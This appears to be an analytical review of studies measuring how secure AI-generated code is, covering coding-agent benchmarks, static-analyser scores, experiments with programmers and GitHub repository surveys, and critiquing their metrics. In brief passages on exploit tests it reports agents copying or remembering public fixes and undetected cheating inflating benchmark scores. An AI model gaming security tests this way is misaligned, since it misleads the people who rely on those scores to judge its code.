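Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, extended SusVibes to 200 tasks from 108 projects. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives the September 2026 results. The last column here is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model and agent | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
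| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |

These models are much better than those in the original SusVibes study, but more than half of their working solutions still fail the security tests.

Endor Labs excludes tasks whose tests are too strict. The published percentages fit a total of 179 scored tasks, so Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 66 tasks to 61. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 37.4%, which is 67 tasks. Endor Labs advises allowing a margin of two to three percentage points, based on repeated runs of a small subset, so the top three models are close to a tie. GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly behind.

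The agent software also affects results. On Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard with results up to May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a joint pass rate of 20.7% in the code editor Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code. A model's rank can therefore depend partly on the tool it runs in.

### Pass rates that rely on an analyser

Veracode's pass rates are much higher, because they measure something easier. According to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the model has to fill in the missing part of each of 80 functions, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. Veracode checks that the code compiles and then runs its own analyser, but it doesn't test whether the function works, so a model that filled the gap in a database function with `return []` would pass.

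GPT-5.5 had the highest score in summer 2026, at 68%. With 80 tasks, the margin of error on that score is about ten points, so GPT-5.5 isn't clearly ahead of the three other models that scored above 60%.

Veracode chose the four types of flaw partly because its analyser detects them accurately. This should keep errors low, but it leaves out the many flaws that are hard for analysers to detect. Two of the four also depend on context that the model doesn't have, such as whether a username that a function writes to a log may contain hostile text. Models passed 12% of the log injection tasks, compared with 83% for SQL injection. The low figure is useful evidence that models rarely clean text before logging it, but not every function that omits this step would be exploitable in a real program.

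In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), the security company IOActive gave 27 models and coding tools 730 prompts and scored the code with 72 automated detectors. StarCoder2, a small open model, ranked surprisingly high, coming fourth with 62.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (55.9%). StarCoder2 may write safer code by default, or, as a weaker model, it may leave out the parts of a program where mistakes are likely. Detectors alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

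### Do analyser rankings agree with attacks?

No published study appears to rank the same models both by findings per line and by successful attacks. The closest is by Lunghi and colleagues, who report, for three models, how many working programs Semgrep or Bandit flagged and how many an independent check found insecure. That check was BaxBench's attacks, the security tests in the SecEvalPlus benchmark or, for RiskyPy, a language model acting as judge.

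| Share of working programs | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench: insecure | 41.0% | 61.2% | 66.7% |
| BaxBench: flagged | 34.3% | 37.3% | 83.3% |
| SecEvalPlus: insecure | 62.0% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| SecEvalPlus: flagged | 3.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| RiskyPy: insecure | 45.5% | 58.0% | 56.6% |
| RiskyPy: flagged | 89.6% | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The analysers ranked the models correctly on the first two benchmarks. On RiskyPy, however, they flagged DeepSeek's programs most often, even though the judge rated them the least insecure.

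The two agreements are weak evidence. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random order would be right one time in six. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote only 12 working programs for BaxBench. On SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged about 12, 15 and 6 programs, and they caught only 4% to 6% of the insecure programs.

The flags are also poor predictors of whether an individual program is exploitable. Attacks succeeded against 38.6% of DeepSeek's flagged BaxBench applications and 41.0% of all its working ones, so a flagged application was no more likely to be exploitable than the rest. Many of the flags came from the rule about server addresses, which is unrelated to the attacks.

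The disagreement on RiskyPy is also uncertain. Its designers chose tasks on which analysers raise warnings, and security is hard to judge on those tasks. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33. The judge agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

Sonar and Endor Labs tested four of the same models in separate studies, so their results allow another rough comparison. CSRM is calculated from Sonar's counts, as before.

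| Model | CSRM (lower is better) | Vulnerabilities per MLOC | Joint pass rate, Endor Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.71 | 68 | 22.4% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.78 | 197 | 20.1% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.71 | 314 | 14.5% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.99 | 251 | 32.4% (Claude Code) |

CSRM ranks Opus 5 worst of the four models and Opus 4.8 joint first, whereas the security tests rank Opus 5 first and Opus 4.8 last. Vulnerabilities per line agree more closely with the tests, putting the other three models in the same order but Opus 5 third. Ranking the models by the secure share of their working code gives the same order as the security tests, so Opus 5's lead isn't simply due to completing more tasks.

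Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the studies differ in almost every respect. Sonar's tasks are mostly self-contained Java programs, while Endor Labs uses agents in large Python projects and tells them to follow good security practice. A model could easily do well in one study and badly in the other. Still, anyone who used CSRM to choose between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for work like Endor Labs' tasks would have picked the wrong model.

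### What exploit tests miss

An attack finds only the flaws that its author thought of. BaxBench covers 13 CWE types, with an average of 3.3 per application. SusVibes covers 79, but a typical task has 67 functional tests and only three or four security tests. Those security tests all target a previously fixed vulnerability, so an agent that avoids it but adds an injection flaw elsewhere in the feature can still pass.

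Attacks also fail against a program that doesn't run. When Lunghi and colleagues gave DeepSeek Semgrep's warnings on the BaxBench tasks, the share of its applications that could be exploited fell from 32% to 22%. Judged by attacks alone, the warnings would have seemed to help, but the share of applications that passed the functional tests fell from 66% to 48%, and the share that passed both kinds of test fell from 39% to 29%.

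Some security tests reject secure code. A test written for one repair may check for a particular function name or error message that an equally safe solution won't have. Zhao and colleagues checked all their security tests by hand and rewrote those that were too specific. Endor Labs' exclusions suggest that about one task in ten still had this problem.

Tests based on public repairs have a further weakness, because an agent may find or remember the original fix. Endor Labs looks for signs of this and removes confirmed cases from the score. In the September results, it removed none for Astra, 17 for Fable 5.1 and 38 (21% of all tasks) for Opus 5. This may be too harsh, because a model that copied a fix might have been able to write a secure solution itself.

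In June, Compagna (2026) reported that faults in the security scoring and undetected cheating had inflated some earlier scores. In April, Endor Labs had announced a joint pass rate of 22.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor, but its leaderboard later showed 18.4%.

The tests are also expensive to create. Experts wrote BaxBench's attacks and refined them on sample solutions, and Zhao and colleagues got only 186 usable tasks from more than 20,000 vulnerability fixes. Running the tests is cheaper. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) puts the cost of Fable 5.1's solutions at about $10 for each one that passed the security tests, or less than $700 for the whole run. But a company that asks an agent for a new feature has no hidden security tests for it. Haynes estimates that reviewing all the code from that run by hand would cost about $7,800, because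 nobody could tell in advance which solutions were secure. An analyser can help reviewers decide what to read first, but code without warnings still needs a review.

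## Experiments with programmers and studies of public repositories

Most benchmarks score a model's code before anyone edits it. In practice, a programmer accepts some suggestions, edits others and writes the rest of the code, so the finished program may be more or less secure than the model's output. Some researchers study this by giving programmers a task with or without an AI assistant. Others search public repositories for code that people say an AI tool wrote.

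### A shopping list in C

Two early experiments, both presented at security conferences in 2023, seem to disagree about whether assistants make code less secure. In the first, *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C. The students had two weeks to complete 11 functions, such as adding an item or saving the list to a file. Half the students got suggestions from a small version of Codex (OpenAI's 2021 model, not the later agent of the same name).

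Static analysers made too many mistakes on this code, so three of the researchers read all of it together, which took 66 person-hours. Because about a third of the programs didn't compile as a whole, the researchers tested each function separately, using their own correct versions of the other functions. They called a weakness severe if its type was in MITRE's top 25.

| In functions that compiled | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
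|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 139 | 204 | +47% |
| Severe weaknesses | 290 | 451 | +56% |
| Severe weaknesses per function | 2.09 | 2.21 | +6% |

However, the students with AI wrote code with fewer severe weaknesses per line, up to 22% fewer in functions that passed the basic tests. Their code had slightly more severe weaknesses per function, and many more in total because they got more functions to compile.

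The study's main conclusion, that AI users produced severe bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than non-users, is based on bugs per line of code. The researchers chose 10% as a tolerable increase and tested whether they could rule out a larger one. They could rule it out for functions that compiled, but the result for functions that also passed the tests narrowly missed statistical significance.

In functions that passed the tests, the AI group had about 5% more severe weaknesses per function but 22% fewer per line. The AI group's code was longer, at 281 lines per student compared with 248, but this doesn't fully explain why the two rates differ in direction. If both rates were the same kind of average, the AI group's functions would have to be about a third longer than the other group's. Yet the AI group wrote only 13% more code in total, while completing more functions.

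Different averaging methods probably explain some of the gap. The per-line figure averages the students' individual ratios, whereas the per-function figure pools all the functions. A student with one short, faulty function therefore affects the per-line figure much more than the per-function figure. The 6% difference per function also depends on the weighting. If each of the 11 functions counts equally, the averages are 1.82 without AI and 1.85 with it.

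The researchers also traced the origin of 564 bugs in the AI group's code. The students had written 60% of the lines and introduced 63% of the bugs, so their lines were about as buggy as the model's. The model also copied their mistakes. Seven students introduced a particular memory bug before the model had suggested it, and the model then suggested the same bug to five of them.

### Secure and insecure answers

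In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave short programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students, of whom 33 could use a larger Codex model and 14 could not. Two raters graded each answer for correctness and security, but the study didn't take code length into account. The table gives the share of answers that were fully secure and the share that were both correct and fully secure.

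| Task | Secure, with AI | Secure, without | Correct and secure, with AI | Correct and secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

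Participants without AI gave secure answers more often on the first four tasks. On the C task, the AI group did better on security alone, but none of its answers were both correct and fully secure. Some participants solved an easier version of the problem, for example by leaving out the commas, which gave them fewer chances to make a security mistake.

Perry and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their summary, in which they state that people with AI wrote "significantly less secure code". The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person changes its result by seven percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the overall difference just missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.056). No difference on any single task met the stricter threshold they used to allow for multiple tests.

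The paper's results for the database task, which tests for the same flaw as `find_orders`, are also inconsistent. Its text reports that 36% of the AI group and 7% of the others wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, a significant difference. But its table gives 21% for the others, or three people instead of one, and only that figure makes the column add up to about 100%. If the table is right, the difference could easily be due to chance.

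### How much the measure explains

Egli and Balebako argue that studies of AI-written code often reach different conclusions because their methods and settings differ. *Lost at C* supports this, since a reader can conclude from the same 58 programs either that AI helped security or that it harmed it. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the study of public repositories, cites *Lost at C* as finding better security with AI, but this is true only when security is measured per line of code.

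The measure probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Perry and colleagues' results on their one C task were inconclusive, much like those of *Lost at C*, perhaps because people can easily make mistakes when manipulating memory in C even without an assistant. Perry and colleagues found the clearest differences in tasks such as encryption, where the assistant often suggested an unsafe method or library that a person might have avoided after reading the documentation.

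Neither study's results can be converted into the other's measure. Perry and colleagues don't report the length of the answers, so readers can't calculate a rate per line. Grading the functions in *Lost at C* as secure or insecure would have been of little use, because they had about two severe weaknesses on average and most would probably have failed in both groups.

### Newer experiments

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 159 developers, including freelancers. Each wrote part of a small web application in Python, with functions for registering, logging in, and adding and deleting links. One third used no AI, one third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security.

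They scored each working program from 0 to 5, with one point for storing passwords safely and one for avoiding each of four flaws. This is also a composite score, but a fairly transparent one, because everyone had the same task and a program's length didn't improve its score.

| Group | Working programs, out of 53 | Average score of working programs | Average if broken programs score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
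| No AI | 47 | 1.81 | 1.61 |
| Free Gemini | 41 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Paid Gemini | 50 | 2.26 | 2.13 |

The differences between the groups' scores were not statistically significant. The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows that the free version's small advantage disappears if broken programs count as failures.

The total also doesn't show that Gemini seemed to help with two of the flaws. Unsafe password storage fell from 40% of programs without AI to 19% with it, and SQL injection fell from 21% to about 11%. The other three flaws were almost as common with AI as without it. For example, about 95% of programs in both conditions were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site. A company that cared mainly about injection and stolen passwords might give these gains more weight than the total does.

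*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional developers. Each completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot (running on GPT-4o) and one without. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to use Google's OAuth system, which lets a program read a user's Gmail inbox without knowing the password.

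With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the OAuth task working, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the solutions to either task were fully secure, so the joint pass rate was zero in both conditions, but Copilot doubled the number of working, insecure OAuth programs. This would increase the risk for a company that released whatever worked, even though each program was about as flawed as those written without Copilot.

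A pass-or-fail measure can't show small improvements if everyone fails. On the connection task, Mousavi and colleagues looked for three types of mistake. Every program failed to check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. Counting mistakes doesn't show much improvement either, since the 22 programs written without Copilot had 43 in total and the 22 written with it had 41.

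A score based on a static analyser would have missed many of these mistakes. In preliminary tests, CryptoGuard, a tool for finding misuse of security functions, was not effective at detecting the relevant mistakes in the connection task. The researchers knew of no tool that could find the OAuth mistakes, so two people reviewed all the code by hand.

The way developers used Copilot also affected the outcome, so a score for Copilot partly measures its users' habits. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately asked it about security. When the researchers later reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption versions, but only 42% of the missing certificate checks.

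### Lines per CWE on GitHub

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (October 2025), Schreiber and Tippe studied code already on GitHub. In February 2024, they searched for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". After removing duplicates, text files and files in other languages, they had 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They excluded 586 because the phrase wasn't in a comment. CodeQL found 4,241 CWE instances in the rest, concentrated in 861 files (12.1%).

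The paper reports 1,739 lines per CWE for Copilot's Python code and 399 for ChatGPT's, a more than fourfold difference in Copilot's favor. Dividing the paper's total lines by its total CWE instances gives very different results, which do not appear in the paper and are shown in the last column below. Higher is better in both columns.

| Tool and language | Lines | CWE instances | Published lines per CWE | Lines per CWE from totals |
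|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Python | 38,697 | 238 | 1,739 | 163 |
| ChatGPT, Python | 565,991 | 2,468 | 399 | 229 |
| Copilot, JavaScript | 12,817 | 40 | 393 | 320 |
| ChatGPT, JavaScript | 371,251 | 1,371 | 932 | 271 |
| Copilot, TypeScript | 13,187 | 17 | 905 | 776 |
| ChatGPT, TypeScript | 224,468 | 104 | 444 | 2,158 |

The totals reverse the order of the two tools in all three languages. This matters because the paper suggests that organisations might prefer Copilot for Python and TypeScript, and ChatGPT for JavaScript.

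The recalculation is approximate because the line totals cover 7,696 files while the CWE counts cover 7,117, and the line totals may include code above the comment that mentions the AI tool. If the extra lines are spread evenly, they make every figure somewhat too high but don't change the order.

The row for Tabnine, another coding assistant, suggests how the published figures were calculated. It lists one TypeScript file with one CWE instance and 54 lines per CWE, although the study had 15 such files with 1,857 lines. The average therefore seems to include only files with findings. This leaves out all the clean files, which are a large part of the code that a density should cover.

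The number of lines per CWE can't be a simple average over the files with findings. Copilot had 32 Python files with findings, and an average of 1,739 lines per CWE across them would require at least 55,648 lines, more than all of its Python files contain. The paper's overall figure of 650 matches an average of the rows weighted by their number of CWE instances. This may be because each finding contributed the length of its file to the average.

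If so, the published figure measures how long the files with findings are, not how rare findings are. A 2,000-line file with 50 findings would score 2,000, while a 100-line file with one finding would score 100, so the first file would look twenty times better despite having two and a half times as many findings per line.

The recalculated figures don't establish which tool is safer either. Copilot's TypeScript result is based on 17 findings, and CodeQL may have missed some flaws because it reported syntax errors in 41 of Copilot's 69 TypeScript files. In Python, CodeQL found at least one CWE instance in 18.5% of Copilot's files and 16.2% of ChatGPT's. Copilot would have matched ChatGPT's rate with about four fewer affected files, a difference that chance could easily produce.

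The same caution applies to Amazon CodeWhisperer, which had no findings, because the sample included only 30 of its files, 28 of them in TypeScript. If its TypeScript files had findings at the same 2.5% rate as ChatGPT's, a sample of 28 would have about an even chance of containing none.

### Unused variables again

Many of the weaknesses in the Copilot code resembled the unused `limit` in `find_orders`. Of the 238 CWE instances in its Python files, 136 (57%) were values assigned to a variable and never used. Another 51 involved catching errors too broadly or ignoring them. Leaving out only the unused assignments raises Copilot's recalculated figure from 163 lines per CWE to 379.

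Schreiber and Tippe also looked up the average severity of vulnerabilities of each type in the National Vulnerability Database. SQL injection was the most severe type they found, with an average CVSS score of 8.76. But it isn't among the five most common types for any tool in any language, so it has little effect on the number of lines per CWE.

### AI and human code from the same repositories

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared AI-written code with human-written code. They extended the search to 11 AI tools and to repositories up to the end of 2025. They then used rules, a language model and manual checks to remove comments that mentioned an AI tool without marking code as AI-written, such as comments in a program that sends requests to ChatGPT.

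They also tried to work out which code each comment referred to. A comment above a function usually describes that function, while one at the top of a file describes the whole file. Schreiber and Tippe had treated everything after the comment as AI-generated. In their data, the first security finding came a median of 43 lines after the comment, so a different author may have written that code.

For each piece of AI code, Mao and colleagues looked for one or two pieces of human code that met these conditions:

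- It was in the same repository and programming language, and as close as possible in the folder structure.
- It was usually within 20% of the AI code's length.
- It dated from a stable period before the first sign of AI use in the repository.

This produced matches for 36,855 functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files. Matching by length greatly reduces the bias from dividing by the number of lines, and using older code makes it less likely that the "human" examples contain unlabelled AI code.

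| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk alerts | 0.514 | 0.52 |

The AI code had 26% fewer alerts per line than the human code but almost exactly the same density of high-risk alerts, so there is little sign that it was safer. Unused assignments and dead code made up 44.6% of the alerts in AI code and 51.0% in human code. If those shares apply to the densities in the table, the AI code's greater tidiness in these two categories accounts for about 70% of the overall difference.

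Even the tie on high-risk alerts is an average of results that differ by language. AI code had more of these alerts per line in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. With a different mix of languages, either side could have had fewer overall.

Mao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies of code taken straight from models, including Cotroneo and colleagues' comparison, in which AI code had more CWE findings than human code. One likely reason for the difference is that programmers review and correct AI code before they keep it. Another possible reason is that Mao and colleagues took their human examples from the same projects as the AI code, while Cotroneo and colleagues took theirs from a collection that favours popular projects.

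### Who wrote the code?

Repository studies rely on people to say that they used AI, and many don't say so. Schreiber and Tippe suggest that those who disclose it may be less experienced, working on educational projects, or unusually careful about documentation. About 61% of the repositories in their study had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, so many were probably small personal projects.

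The labels are also often misleading. When Mao and colleagues applied the earlier study's filtering to the results of their larger search, 44,616 files remained. Their stricter checks reduced this to 19,816, fewer than half. Some of the drop may come from their longer list of AI tools, but the size of the drop suggests that the earlier study's files also include much code that no AI wrote.

Their own labels are better but not perfect. In manual checks, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files labelled as AI-generated did seem to be. If 13% of the "AI" code was actually human-written, with the same alert density as the other human code, the true density for AI code would be about 9.5 alerts per 1,000 lines instead of 10.04. Such mislabelling makes the two groups look more alike, so it wouldn't explain the gap in total alerts, but it could slightly obscure a difference in high-risk ones.

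Human edits are harder to correct for. A programmer may have repaired a query vulnerable to injection that the model wrote, or copied safe code into a place where it became unsafe. The final file doesn't include the prompt or the model's original answer, and rejected answers never appear. If people tend to reject obviously insecure code, the code on GitHub will look safer than the model's average output.

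People also choose different AI tools for different jobs. In Schreiber and Tippe's wider set of 10,387 files, C and C++ made up 40% of the Copilot files but 6% of the ChatGPT files. CodeWhisperer was about 22 times as common among contributors with corporate email addresses as in the whole set. Even within one language, the opportunities to make a security mistake differ between a company's internal tool and a student's homework, so differences between the users of two AI tools may explain a difference in their results.

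Code on GitHub shows what people kept after checking and editing it, in projects much more varied than any benchmark, so it is useful for estimating what reviewers are likely to find in practice. It would be much better evidence for ranking models if programmers recorded the model, the prompt and the original answer alongside the code they kept. Researchers could then match different models' answers within the same repository, as Mao and colleagues matched AI code with human code, and see how much of each answer programmers kept.
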